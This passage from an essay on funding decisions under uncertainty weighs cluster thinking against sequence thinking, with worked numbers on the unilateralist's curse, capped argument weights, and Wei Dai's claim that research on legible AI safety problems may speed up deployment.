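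Allowing for error shrinks the best guess for the strange project but leaves it positive, so this supports the second premise less than it seems to. The best guess turns negative only if we assume that strange projects are harmful on average. If their average value is −20 instead of zero, for example, the best guess becomes −6. Karnofsky's argument shows that people overestimate unusual plans, but a defender who wants to prevent sign errors needs the stronger claim that the typical unusual plan does harm.

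His comparison with financial markets has the same gap. He wrote that an amateur trader should generally assume that their opinions about stocks have zero expected value, because so many able people have already looked for bargains. But zero expected value is not negative, and the amateur loses money on average because of the broker's fee, which again is charged whether or not the reasoning is right. Acts that break a promise or a law always have a similar built-in downside, but for an unusual research grant it may be no more than the money.

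The second premise also assumes that ordinary actions are fairly safe. If everybody in the drunk's village drove home from the pub, staying close to normal behaviour would mean driving home drunk. AI may have the same problem if building ever more powerful systems has become normal.

Defenders can reply that people have at least tried the ordinary actions, so the worst consequences have had time to emerge. This reply works well for vaccines but is weaker where harm would be slow to appear or hard to trace, as with a safety technique that reassures people too much. Defenders can also say that the premise only requires ordinary actions to be safer on average than strange ones. That is reasonable guidance for someone who knows nothing else about the action. The foundation that has read Dai does know something else, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

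### What experts and common sense might know

Karnofsky expected most of the impact of altruistic action to come from effects that nobody had listed. He thought expert opinion was often a good guide to "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point". He also thought that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpected good results, and violating it to unexpected bad ones.

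An opinion can reflect an argument its holders have never heard, as a story retold in *Common sense as a prior* (Beckstead, 2013) shows. Villagers in Java treated children with night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers could not see how this would help until they attended some sessions and noticed that the villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver. Liver is full of vitamin A, which the children lacked. The villagers did not count the meal as part of the treatment. For generations they had kept a remedy that worked, but they were wrong about why it worked. A visitor who refuted their theory and talked them out of the remedy would have harmed the children.

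Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their standards "elite common sense", and suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-quality education as a rough guide to who they are. Their view is a prior, a starting point that enough evidence can overturn. He advises choosing the coalition by signs of competence that many people would accept, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. He considers this a danger for effective altruists in particular.

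He also proposes testing unusual views by trying to convince that coalition. Winning the argument is not enough. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue an ordinary student who believes in evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that someone else could out-argue the creationist.

Beckstead responds to the objection that common sense is often wrong by asking whether it is less reliable than the person objecting. Someone who learns that traders are bad at pricing derivatives has no reason to trust his own prices more, unless he can show that he is less prone to the same mistakes. This is a strong answer to many lazy dismissals of experts, but it establishes only that common sense is more reliable than the average dissenter. The third premise requires common sense to be informative about which actions do harm, and on a new enough question both the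 experts and the dissenter could be guessing.

The Java remedy was reliable because many families had used it over a long period and could see whether children recovered. Rules against lying and stealing have an even longer history. Decisions about machines that might outthink everyone have no such history, so experience has not yet weeded out the bad customs. Beckstead expects people to take more care over accuracy when mistakes would soon hurt them, but not necessarily when the risks and rewards are far off. He thought his framework was weakest where a bet against common sense has a large upside, little downside and a quick result. Many AI projects offer no quick result, which makes it risky to defy common sense about them, but also means that people have had little chance to correct it.

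Years before writing about legible problems, Dai commented on Beckstead's essay with an example of expert opinion failing to reach the people who needed it. The companies behind Blu-ray bought a copy-protection system called BD+ for several million dollars, and one analyst expected it to last ten years. Hackers broke it about a month after the first discs using it went on sale. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but the sellers had no reason to say so. The companies presumably asked outside consultants, who could not break the system themselves and were embarrassed to guess that others could. Beckstead replied that the executives had lacked access to the relevant experts and should have been very modest in their opinions. He added that elite common sense had perhaps just been wrong.

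Dai suggested asking whether these consultants would have passed on bad news if there had been any. A foundation could ask whether its own advisers would know if a popular line of safety research were doing harm, and whether they would say so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, also worried that people would adjust their choice of experts until they got the answer they wanted. He considered leading AI researchers poorly motivated to think about making AI safe. Beckstead agreed that people should pick their indicators of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them.

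In the GiveWell essay and its comments, Karnofsky reports both successes and failures with cluster thinking. It made him doubt claims that some causes were vastly better than others before he had considered flow-through effects, the indirect consequences of helping people, which gave him a further reason for doubt. This is what the third premise predicts. But he also resisted several ideas that at first looked to him like naive chains of logic and that he later came to see as extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries and the gains from letting workers move between countries.

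Defenders can fairly point out that no decision about AI is entirely new. If the line between familiar and unfamiliar problems is as blurred as *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, suggests, experience becomes less useful gradually as problems become less familiar. A foundation can then use experts and track records to judge whether a research team will deliver, or whether officials will enforce a new law. It has much less evidence about whether solving one safety problem will make companies deploy their models sooner, and whether the grant does more good than harm may depend on questions of this second kind.

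### One actor or a majority

The fourth premise needs numbers, and the most useful ones come from a model of several people who are each free to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a case in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. All twenty mean well and none has biased judgement, but the most optimistic one decides the outcome, and the most optimistic member of a large group is probably too optimistic.

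In the model, each actor estimates the value of an act with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five actors and *p* = 10%, this is 41%. If the five must decide by majority vote, a harmful act goes ahead only if at least three of them are mistaken, which has a probability of under 1%.

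Suppose an act is good but strange, so that each of five actors has only a 40% chance of recognising its value. If any one of them may proceed alone, somebody will do it 92% of the time. If they vote, it wins a majority only 32% of the time, and with eleven voters the figure falls to 25%. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, but it assumes that each judge is right more than half the time. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less reliable.

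| Rule for five actors | Harmful act goes ahead | Good but strange act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 41% | 92% |
| Any two must agree | 8% | 66% |
| One appointed actor decides | 10% | 40% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 32% |

Bostrom and colleagues note that appointing one person to decide, such as the tallest, would remove the group's bias towards action, though not that person's own mistakes. Compared with that rule, a majority vote stops more than nine tenths of the harmful acts that would otherwise go ahead and loses only a fifth of the good ones. Compared with letting any member act alone, it loses almost two thirds of the good ones.

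Whether the majority rule beats the free-for-all depends on how many strange proposals are harmful and how much damage they do. If harmful acts do as much damage as good ones do good, the vote is better only when more than about 60% of strange proposals are harmful. If harmful acts do ten times as much damage, that threshold falls to about 13%. The fourth premise therefore holds easily for dangerous technologies and much less easily for research ideas that at worst waste some money. All these figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently, and the protection is weaker if they do not.

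People can get much of the benefit without a vote by learning from each other's refusals. Suppose that half of strange proposals are good. A foundation likes one, which raises the probability that it is good to 80%. The foundation then learns that four other funders, judging independently, thought the project harmful, and the probability drops to 44%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse arises when people ignore their own fallibility and is not an inevitable flaw of collective action. In the original paper's model, where an act's value and each actor's error both have a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate of the value is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. For people who can't do these calculations, Bostrom and colleagues suggest "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to the group in what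 they do but not in what they believe.

Some historical cases count against this advice. Galileo defied the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is far from clear whether a habit of conformity would have improved the past. Bostrom and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest. Humanity may have made one big bet on science, through many people, and been lucky. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If the last explanation still applies, removing the curse without also reducing deference would make matters worse. That explanation may apply less to effective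 altruists, who Karnofsky thinks defer too little to convention.

The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong. A vote among AI companies on whether to train a more powerful model would leave out everyone who thought starting such a company was a bad idea.

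### Partial wins

So far, cluster thinking has mostly appeared as a reason for restraint, but some of its defenders also value it for encouraging modest steps that someone relying on a single model would dismiss. One defender found that people at an effective altruism conference often dismissed a policy or technical win because they thought it would not matter without some other, harder achievement. The defender thought such wins were well worth having, since the harder achievement might never happen and the smaller win could then matter a great deal.

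A critic replied that this was an argument for better models, because a sequence thinker can include any believable story in which the partial win helps. The other side answered that people who rely on one model tend to leave out causal links, and so conclude that a step is useless when it is not. The critic doubted that sequence thinkers are especially prone to this and suspected that the claim rested on impressions, though neither side had a track record to support its view.

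*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes the disagreement well. Some people see AI safety as a wall, where every brick helps. The post's author works on standards for AI evaluations and justifies this by saying that a mature field needs them, though without a complete account of how they would save the world. Others see AI safety as a bridge, which is no use until it reaches the far bank. The post's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for an international treaty because it believes nothing less will be enough. People who think this way consider half measures useless at best and possibly counterproductive.

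Suppose the partial win is a law that makes companies publish their safety tests, and the harder achievement is a treaty worth 100 units with a 10% chance of happening. If the law is worthless without further steps and has no effect on the treaty, it adds nothing. If instead the law has a 3% chance of averting the disaster by itself when there is no treaty, and averting it is also worth 100 units, the law is worth +2.7. If the law also makes politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem, and the chance of a treaty falls from 10% to 5% as a result, the law is worth about −2.2.

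The critic is right that explicit models can handle all three cases. A cluster thinker would probably approve of the law in each case, because it resembles good laws and experts like it. This improves on the crude model with no arrows, but it is a sign error if the last model is correct. Cluster thinking helps correct the tendency to underrate small steps here, but it doesn't help identify small steps that get in the way of large ones.

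### Bold acts and respectable ones

The simplified formula for capped weight shows why the protection is so uneven. Suppose a foundation is tempted to exaggerate its evidence to legislators so that they pass a safety law. Under common-sense morality, the deception has a value of −5. This perspective is fairly robust and has a cap of 10, so the −5 counts in full. Under a speculative argument, the law will do 1,000 units of good, but the argument's cap is 2, and only 2 units count. The total is −3, so the foundation tells the truth.

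Next, the foundation considers the grant for research on a legible safety problem. The direct benefit is +5, again from a robust perspective. On a speculative argument, earlier deployment will do 1,000 units of harm, but the foundation caps this at 2, as before. The total is +3, so the foundation makes the grant. The same cap stopped the first act, where the harm was plain and the benefit speculative, but it allows this grant because the harm is now the speculative part.

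Cluster thinking is therefore well suited to catching acts that do obvious harm for the sake of a distant good. Karnofsky had these acts in mind when he wrote about violent fanatics, such as those who used Marxist reasoning to justify terrible damage. He argued that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be, but acknowledged that a fanatic can overrate how robust it is. Such acts break norms and usually alarm experts and ordinary people alike, unlike a respectable project with a hidden side effect.

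One historical case in Bostrom and colleagues belongs with the respectable projects. In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm and might provide "a touch of home". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin acted alone, but it is hard to believe a panel of his neighbours would have been shocked by the idea. Voting protects against one person's unusual mistake but does little to prevent a mistake most people would make.

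Some defenders want a caution that goes beyond respect for convention. *Why EA needs to be more conservative* recommends prudence and puts avoiding bad outcomes well above achieving good ones. The conservatives it describes also distrust respectable projects, because they think government spending on a problem can encourage more of that problem. A commenter on the essay agreed that trusting one's gut is often wise but objected to avoiding moral reflection merely to look normal. If the foundation followed the essay's advice by raising the cap on arguments about harm from 2 to 10, and left the cap on arguments about benefit unchanged, it would refuse the grant as well as the deception.

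A drawback of weighing many perspectives is that speculative arguments about harm are easy to make. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an initiative. If each of five critics independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and any of them can block it, they will block 41% of good projects.

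## When a decisive argument is outvoted

A cap on speculative arguments keeps a lone critic from blocking good projects, but the cap also applies when the critic is right. Readers of Karnofsky's GiveWell essay raised that problem within days.

### A possible meltdown and a larger universe

Nick Beckstead imagined someone who sees a way an action might cause a nuclear meltdown, and whose only reasons to go ahead are that holding back would be weird, rude and against company policy. If each perspective is weighted by its certainty, the person goes ahead, because the rudeness is obvious and the meltdown is only a possibility. Beckstead wanted a method that lets one very uncertain but very important perspective outweigh the others. He also worried that cluster thinking might favour an opera charity with excellent staff, great transparency and plenty of room for more money over a vaccination charity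 that was average in those respects.

Karnofsky replied that certainty caps a perspective's weight but does not determine it. Rudeness is certain but doesn't matter much, so it counts for little. Suppose the three social objections weigh 1 unit each and the meltdown argument weighs 8, the most its credibility allows. The meltdown argument then wins by 8 to 3. The opera charity usually loses for the same reason, although Karnofsky could imagine preferring a particular opera charity to a particular vaccination charity.

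This reply doesn't help if the meltdown is barely conceivable. With a cap of 2, the risk of meltdown is outvoted 3 to 2 by the three social objections, however many people a meltdown would kill. Karnofsky accepted that a perspective can't determine a decision if it is uncertain enough, because otherwise decisions would again depend on a few uncertain guesses. Beckstead's example leaves out the option of asking a colleague to check, which a sensible engineer would take.

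Robert Wiblin's objection was about scale. He imagined people who believe the solar system is all there is and are comparing a space colonisation charity with one that helps people but doesn't affect colonisation. The space charity scores five out of five for potential impact but loses overall. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, so the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has the top score for potential impact, so it still loses by about the same margin.

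Karnofsky did not think this was necessarily irrational. One could defend it by saying that the weak step was always whether a research charity can bring about colonisation, and more galaxies don't make that likelier. But the donors presumably gave the charity some chance of success, and success is now worth vastly more. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that such enormous ratios often arise because people count the effects on future generations for one cause and not the other. Vaccinated children may also have descendants who settle other planets. Wiblin's example rules this out by assumption, which a donor comparing real charities can't do.

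Wiblin thought sequence thinking had the opposite fault. It is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. He expected both methods to give strange results but worried more about people ignoring scale, so he wanted more sequence thinking. If he was right that cluster thinking fails less often but fails when the most is at stake, it could improve the median outcome and still lower the average.

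### What a cap can cost

Suppose a foundation is considering a research grant worth 10 units by ordinary standards. A critic argues that the grant will also do 200 units of harm. If the critic's argument has probability *p* of being correct, the grant's expected value is 10 − 200*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 5%.

The foundation puts *p* at 10%. The expected harm is then 20 and the grant is worth −10, so a sequence thinker rejects it. A cluster thinker regards the 10% as shaky and caps the argument's weight at 8. The score is then 10 − 8 = +2, so the foundation makes the grant.

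Suppose the foundation makes 100 such grants and that 10% is the correct figure. Ninety grants gain 10 units each and the other ten lose 190 each, for a net loss of 1,000. The median grant is worth +10 and the average grant −10, as Wiblin conjectured. Staff who looked only at how often their grants succeeded would see a 90% success rate.

If arguments of this kind are true only 2% of the time, the same 100 grants gain 600 units, or +6 each, and allowing them under the cap was right. The foundation's estimate of 10% was then five times too high, and the cap corrected for that. The dispute therefore depends on how reliable striking arguments are. A defender of caps has to believe that when people give such an argument a 10% chance of being true, their estimate is usually far too high, while a critic can believe that it is about right or even too low.

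Nobody has collected the figures that would settle this, or counted how often confident judgements about good and harm have flipped. Karnofsky believes that novel ideas are usually flawed but often contain some important insight. For example, he at first underrated the views of long-term-focused effective altruists on which global catastrophes were most worrying. He had not known how much research lay behind those views.

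Scrutiny can correct that kind of mistake. Suppose the foundation's staff study the critic's argument for a month. They still put its probability at 10%, but they now have good reasons for that figure, so they raise the cap to 25. The expected harm of 20 then counts in full, the score falls to −10, and the foundation refuses the grant. A critic of the cap will find it odd that the same best guess led to opposite decisions. A defender of the cap can answer that a first guess of 10% tends to fall when people examine it, but this one stayed at 10% after a month of study.

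More often, study will change the estimate itself. Suppose a review upholds four out of five true arguments and rejects four out of five false ones. An argument with a 10% chance of being true rises to about 31% if upheld and falls to just under 3% if rejected. The break-even is 5%, so the foundation's decision depends on the result of the review. The table gives the total value of 100 grants under three policies, before the cost of the reviews.

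| Policy | If 10% of such arguments are true | If 2% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Make every grant | −1,000 | +600 |
| Refuse every grant | 0 | 0 |
| Review the argument, then decide | +340 | +708 |

A cheap review beats both other policies, whichever side is right about how often striking arguments are true. If 10% are true, the foundation could spend up to 3.4 units on each review and still do better than by refusing everything. If 2% are true, a review is worth only about 1 unit. The review must come before the commitment, because discovering that the argument was right saves nothing once the harm has happened.

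Karnofsky thinks caps on an argument's weight encourage scrutiny, because people with speculative arguments investigate more and improve their case when they have to persuade cluster thinkers. He advised people making such arguments to reduce the uncertainty in them, since an absence of obvious flaws is not enough. But the extra scrutiny only helps if the foundation is willing to wait, because a critic's improvements come too late once the grant is made. The foundation can't wait for every critic, so it needs a rule for choosing which arguments to review.

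### Rival models or overlapping ones

Karnofsky rejected Wiblin's conjecture for two reasons. First, his own examples of drunks and fanatics describe people whose decisions look bad even in expectation, not just most of the time. Second, he relied on a technical supplement to the GiveWell essay, which combines several models of the same choice mathematically. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the supplement's worked example presented medians as expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published both sets of figures.

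In that example, one very uncertain model puts the mean value of an action at about 156 billion, while two others put it at about 2,500. The combined mean is 5,289. Making the uncertain model even more optimistic and uncertain barely changes the combined mean, to 5,310, but substituting a more robust model raises it to 11,674. So in this example the uncertain model has little influence on either the mean or the median.

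The result depends on how one combines the models. The supplement takes a geometric mean of their probability curves, so an outcome counts for much only if every model gives it some probability. Beckstead asked why Karnofsky had not used the more usual approach, which treats the models as rival hypotheses and averages their answers, weighted by probability. With that approach, a 1% chance that the optimistic model is right would add more than 1.5 billion to the total. Karnofsky answered that real perspectives are usually different, often overlapping, ways of reasoning about the same question, and are seldom rivals.

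Cotton-Barratt thought neither approach could be exactly right. No model describes the world perfectly, so one can't assume that exactly one of them is true. But if two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, it is more likely that one of them is badly wrong than that the truth lies halfway between them.

The foundation's grant looks more like a case of rival hypotheses. It is worth +10 if the critic is mistaken and −190 if the critic is right, and a compromise near zero matches neither case. This favours Beckstead's method as long as the argument is either true or false, but many real arguments are true to some degree, or true of only some companies.

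### Wei Dai's argument as a test

Dai's argument about legible safety problems is a good test because it describes a large harm and its steps are open to dispute. According to Dai, leaders delay deployment until the problems they can see are solved, so solving one brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they can't see. The grant for research on keeping models from helping people build bioweapons is a fair case to apply this to, since Dai called that problem highly legible in the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*.

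Dai was reluctant at first to name any hidden problems, since most readers would not understand an example or would dismiss it. Dai describes some likely candidates in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. Looking after AI systems' welfare may depend on understanding consciousness. Advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require progress on the nature of philosophical reasoning, which could take decades.

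The most common objection is that leaders won't wait. One reader expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another responded to the case that prompted the post, Dai's unease on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. This reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. In the reader's view, without Carlsmith the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

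Dai answered a similar objection by saying that one can restate the argument in terms of the problems that would actually delay deployment. The restated argument is valid, but the foundation would still have to find out which problems those are.

*When is AI safety research harmful* describes the waiting more precisely. Developers may accept more risk than is good for society, but they still have a limit. Suppose a company will deploy its system once the risk of disaster is below 10%. Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 9% leads the company to deploy, and the world then faces a 9% risk it would not yet have faced. If the risk was already 8%, the company would have deployed anyway, and research that cuts it to 5% makes that deployment safer. In this model, research is harmful only when it brings the risk below the company's limit. If companies tolerate risks of 20% or more, most safety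 research will be harmless.

Other objections concern the value of the lost time. The reader who defended Carlsmith's move argued that safety work is most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can test their ideas on realistic systems. Problems also tend to become visible around then, so people who avoid visible problems may be avoiding them just when they become easiest to solve. Another reader noted that a problem can be partly visible, and that working on it may help others see it. Research can also make a problem look harder. If every defence against misuse keeps failing, governments may see the results and become more cautious.

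In the discussion of Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), one reader suggested that the longer people have failed to explain how a hidden problem could cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would also lead people to dismiss a serious problem that was hard to explain. Another reader thought companies will ignore whatever is unprofitable for them to understand. If so, Dai's preferred alternative of making hidden problems visible would achieve little.

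If some hidden problems need decades of work, as Dai estimates, losing a few months to one grant would hardly matter. The loss would be serious only if the visible problem would have delayed deployment for a very long time, or if some hidden problems were nearly solved at deployment.

Some writers think safety research does harm in other ways. One of Dai's readers argued that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, giving the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, partly because developers can build faster when they understand their models better. By contrast, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safety measures and slow down, letting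 reckless companies take the lead.

Karnofsky thinks an argument deserves more weight when others that use substantially different models reach the same conclusion. A cluster thinker might therefore raise the cap on Dai's argument after reading these. But some of their assumptions are hard to reconcile. Dai's argument assumes that safety research brings deployment forward, while the argument about reckless companies assumes that it slows careful companies down. Evidence that safety research speeds up careful companies would support Dai's argument but weaken the other, so their agreement that the research may do harm is weaker evidence than it seems.

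### How each style handles it

A sequence thinker would break Dai's argument into steps and estimate the probability of each. She might give a 40% chance that companies would hold back until someone solved the bioweapons problem, a 50% chance that the grant would bring the solution forward, and a 50% chance that people would otherwise have used the lost time to solve a hidden problem. The product is 10%, as in the earlier calculation. If the harm is again 200 units, the grant is worth −10 and she refuses it.

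She can also use her model to decide what to investigate. With the other two steps unchanged, the grant breaks even if there is a 20% chance that companies would hold back. If she studies how companies have behaved so far and lowers her estimate of that chance to 8%, the probability of the whole argument drops to 2%. The grant is then worth +6, and she makes it.

She may also notice a connection that a cluster thinker could miss. If companies would wait for a solution before deployment, somebody would have to solve the bioweapons problem even without the grant, so the direct benefit of +10 would largely disappear in the cases where Dai's first step holds. A cluster thinker who adds up separate verdicts would count the benefit in full. If the benefit disappears entirely in those cases, the break-even chance of companies waiting falls from 20% to about 17%. This change is small, but it could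 be large for a different grant.

All these numbers are guesses, and an overlooked fourth step could change the result as much as any of them. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni doubts that such weighing can avoid an arbitrary judgment, but the sequence thinker can at least say which guess her decision depends on.

One reader of Dai's post had spent some of the previous month thinking about how to prevent AI from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After reading the post, they cared slightly less about this work, which is how a cluster thinker would treat an argument whose weight is capped. If Dai is right, that response is not enough, because the work that continues is doing harm, though little is lost by it if Dai is wrong.

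The cluster thinker also needs to know whether the experts who favour the grant have already taken Dai's argument into account. Dai was struck that nobody could cite an earlier explicit statement of it, after two or three decades of serious discussion of AI risk. But another reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* found the argument obvious, and pointed to a 2023 talk in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked how technical work done now could improve a company's alignment plan once the company is close to deploying transformative AI. The reader took this to mean that researchers who think like Shlegeris already look for problems that companies have missed but will recognise by the time it matters.

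If the foundation's advisers have considered Dai's argument and still favour the grant, their approval is evidence against its conclusion. If they have never considered it, their approval mostly concerns the direct benefits, which Dai doesn't deny, and a cluster thinker who lets them outvote Dai is using their answer to a different question. The foundation could ask the advisers whether they have considered the argument.

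Taking arguments about harm too seriously also has drawbacks. One participant in the discussion complained that the idea that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing a person can do had frightened people away from new approaches to alignment. The participant thought this had done more to prevent progress on hidden problems than to slow AI down. Another was more worried about advancing capabilities than about missed opportunities, and thought the first participant's claim would be hard to study objectively.

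### When the next argument reverses the last

Suppose Dai's argument persuades the foundation and it refuses the grant. A further argument may then reverse that decision too. The deliberation ladders that Bostrom described are sequences of this kind. One of them is about whether to support funding for nanotechnology, and it draws partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*:

1. Support it, because nanotechnology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
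2. Don't support it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Support it, because somebody will almost certainly develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Start a massive project now, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way. An early project starts from less knowledge, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation.
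6. Oppose extra funding, because it would be better to develop superintelligent AI first. AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of AI.
7. Don't oppose it, because a small group can barely slow the field down and would alienate the scientists it might otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

Bostrom thought such ladders were more likely when people try to improve the whole future than when they try to live a good life. Billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of shaping advanced civilisations.

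Dai's argument resembles the fourth step, since both warn that progress will use up time for preparation. The fifth step accepts that preparation time matters but reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that preparation begins at a different point. Dai's conclusion about AI could be reversed in a similar way if, as one of his critics argued, researchers do their most useful work once the problems are visible. In the same talk, Bostrom wanted faster progress on controlling AI but slower progress in computer hardware, partly to leave more time to prepare for advanced AI. Dai's argument opposes speeding up some of the work on control because that would also reduce the time to prepare.

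Because new crucial considerations keep turning up, Bostrom advised people to change their estimates less than the newest argument seems to require. One way is to make only a fixed fraction of the change. In the foundation's case, the critic's argument lowers the grant's value from +10 to −10. If the foundation makes only half that change, the value is 0. The cap of 8 gives a similar result, +2.

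The two methods give different results when the possible harm is larger. If it were 2,000 units instead of 200, a 10% chance of it would lower the grant's value by 200. The fractional discount halves that to 100, which leaves the grant at −90, so the foundation refuses it. Under the cap, the score is still +2. A fractional discount therefore responds to scale, as Wiblin wanted, but for the same reason it doesn't protect against Pascal's mugging if the promised reward is large enough.

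Deliberation ladders are a weaker reason to ignore the newest argument than they might seem. The foundation's original view, that solving a recognised safety problem does good, is also a step on the ladder. If possible further reversals are a reason to doubt Dai's conclusion, they are also a reason to doubt the view that Dai's argument overturned. A cluster thinker can still defend the grant by citing relevant expert advice or a track record, but not just by pointing out that the case for it came first.

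Bostrom also recommended looking for missing considerations and avoiding hasty action, especially if it can't be undone. If the foundation waits, it keeps its money but may lose the research team. If it makes the grant and Dai is right, nobody can recover the time lost to an earlier deployment. That favours a short delay when the argument is new and a review is likely to be informative. It doesn't favour an indefinite delay, because another step on the ladder is always possible.

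Dai would apply the same caution to AI as a whole. When a reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argued that missing considerations leave people clueless about how to reduce AI risk, Dai partly agreed. But Dai thought this problem would affect stopping AI development least, because stopping changes the world less than the alternatives and so has more predictable effects. People could then search patiently for the missing considerations before going ahead. However, governments would probably need to enforce a halt, and Karnofsky's doubts about giving them new powers would apply to that too.

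## Why verdicts drift towards the familiar and the socially safe

Dai's case for stopping AI development shows that the word "conventional" can be ambiguous. A halt would be conservative in the sense that it would leave the technology as it is, but it would also break with almost everything the industry normally does. A cluster thinker who requires stronger support for unusual actions has to decide what counts as usual, and in AI it is usual to build more powerful systems as fast as possible.

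Karnofsky claims that correcting mistakes tends to favour ordinary actions, which gives people an honest reason to stay close to convention. People also do so out of habit or to protect their reputations, and the decision looks the same to an outsider whatever the reason.

### Three routes to one decision

Suppose a team asks a foundation to fund research on how governments could verify an agreement to slow AI development. The staff find the request odd and vote to renew a familiar research programme instead. One programme officer assumes that competent funders have already considered and rejected similar projects. Another is reluctant to cut a programme that is already running. A third expects awkward questions from friends at other foundations.

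Only the officer who relied on other funders' judgement had a reason that bears on which project is better. The fact that a programme already exists is not evidence that it is good. Winding it down may be expensive, but the foundation can estimate that cost like any other. Awkward questions can also do harm if the foundation needs allies, but it would be a mistake to take them as a sign that the project is bad.

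You can often tell these motives apart by asking what would change the vote. The officer who trusts other funders should reconsider after learning that none of them ever saw such a proposal. An officer who prefers whatever is already running would switch sides if the verification team were the one on the payroll. One who fears awkward questions would lose that fear in a secret ballot.

Psychologists have found in many settings that people prefer what already exists. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They describe a study in which researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination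 they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service.

Either group could have sincerely said that experience had taught them which service was best. Habit could explain this, and so could having moved to a home that suited them. Another experiment rules out such explanations. Participants imagined inheriting money and choosing among four investments. An investment became much more popular when the researchers said that much of the money was already in it, although switching cost almost nothing.

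Bostrom and Ord trace part of the bias to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Most changes bring both, so anyone who overweights the losses will reject some changes that are good on balance. A foundation that cuts a programme can see which researchers lose their salaries, but nobody can name the people who would have benefited from the project it turned down.

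Peer approval distorts decisions in a different way, because it affects what advisers say as well as how the foundation uses their advice. Suppose an adviser approves 90% of good familiar projects and 80% of bad ones, since approving a familiar project is never embarrassing, but only 50% of good strange projects and 20% of bad ones. If half the projects of each kind are good, the adviser's approval raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to 53% for a familiar project and to 71% for a strange one. A cluster thinker who counts both approvals equally gives the familiar project credit for support it would probably have received even if it were bad.

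### Whose convention

In his account of regression to normality on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky appeals to conventional wisdom but doesn't say whose, and the groups whose views might qualify disagree about the pace of AI.

The public seems to favour caution. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the campaign's polling, 64% agreed and 5% preferred the status quo. Campaigners choose their own questions, which may have skewed the exact figures, but the gap is very wide.

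Normal practice at AI companies is to keep building. Employees of those companies wrote in July 2026 that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. For years, the convention in the safety field was to work on making AI safe and leave the pace of development to others.

A foundation that defers to the public would therefore favour the verification project, while one that defers to company practice would find it odd. The choice of convention settles much of the question before the weighing starts. If the foundation adopts the convention of its own social circle, it has probably chosen by peer approval and will mistake the result for evidence.

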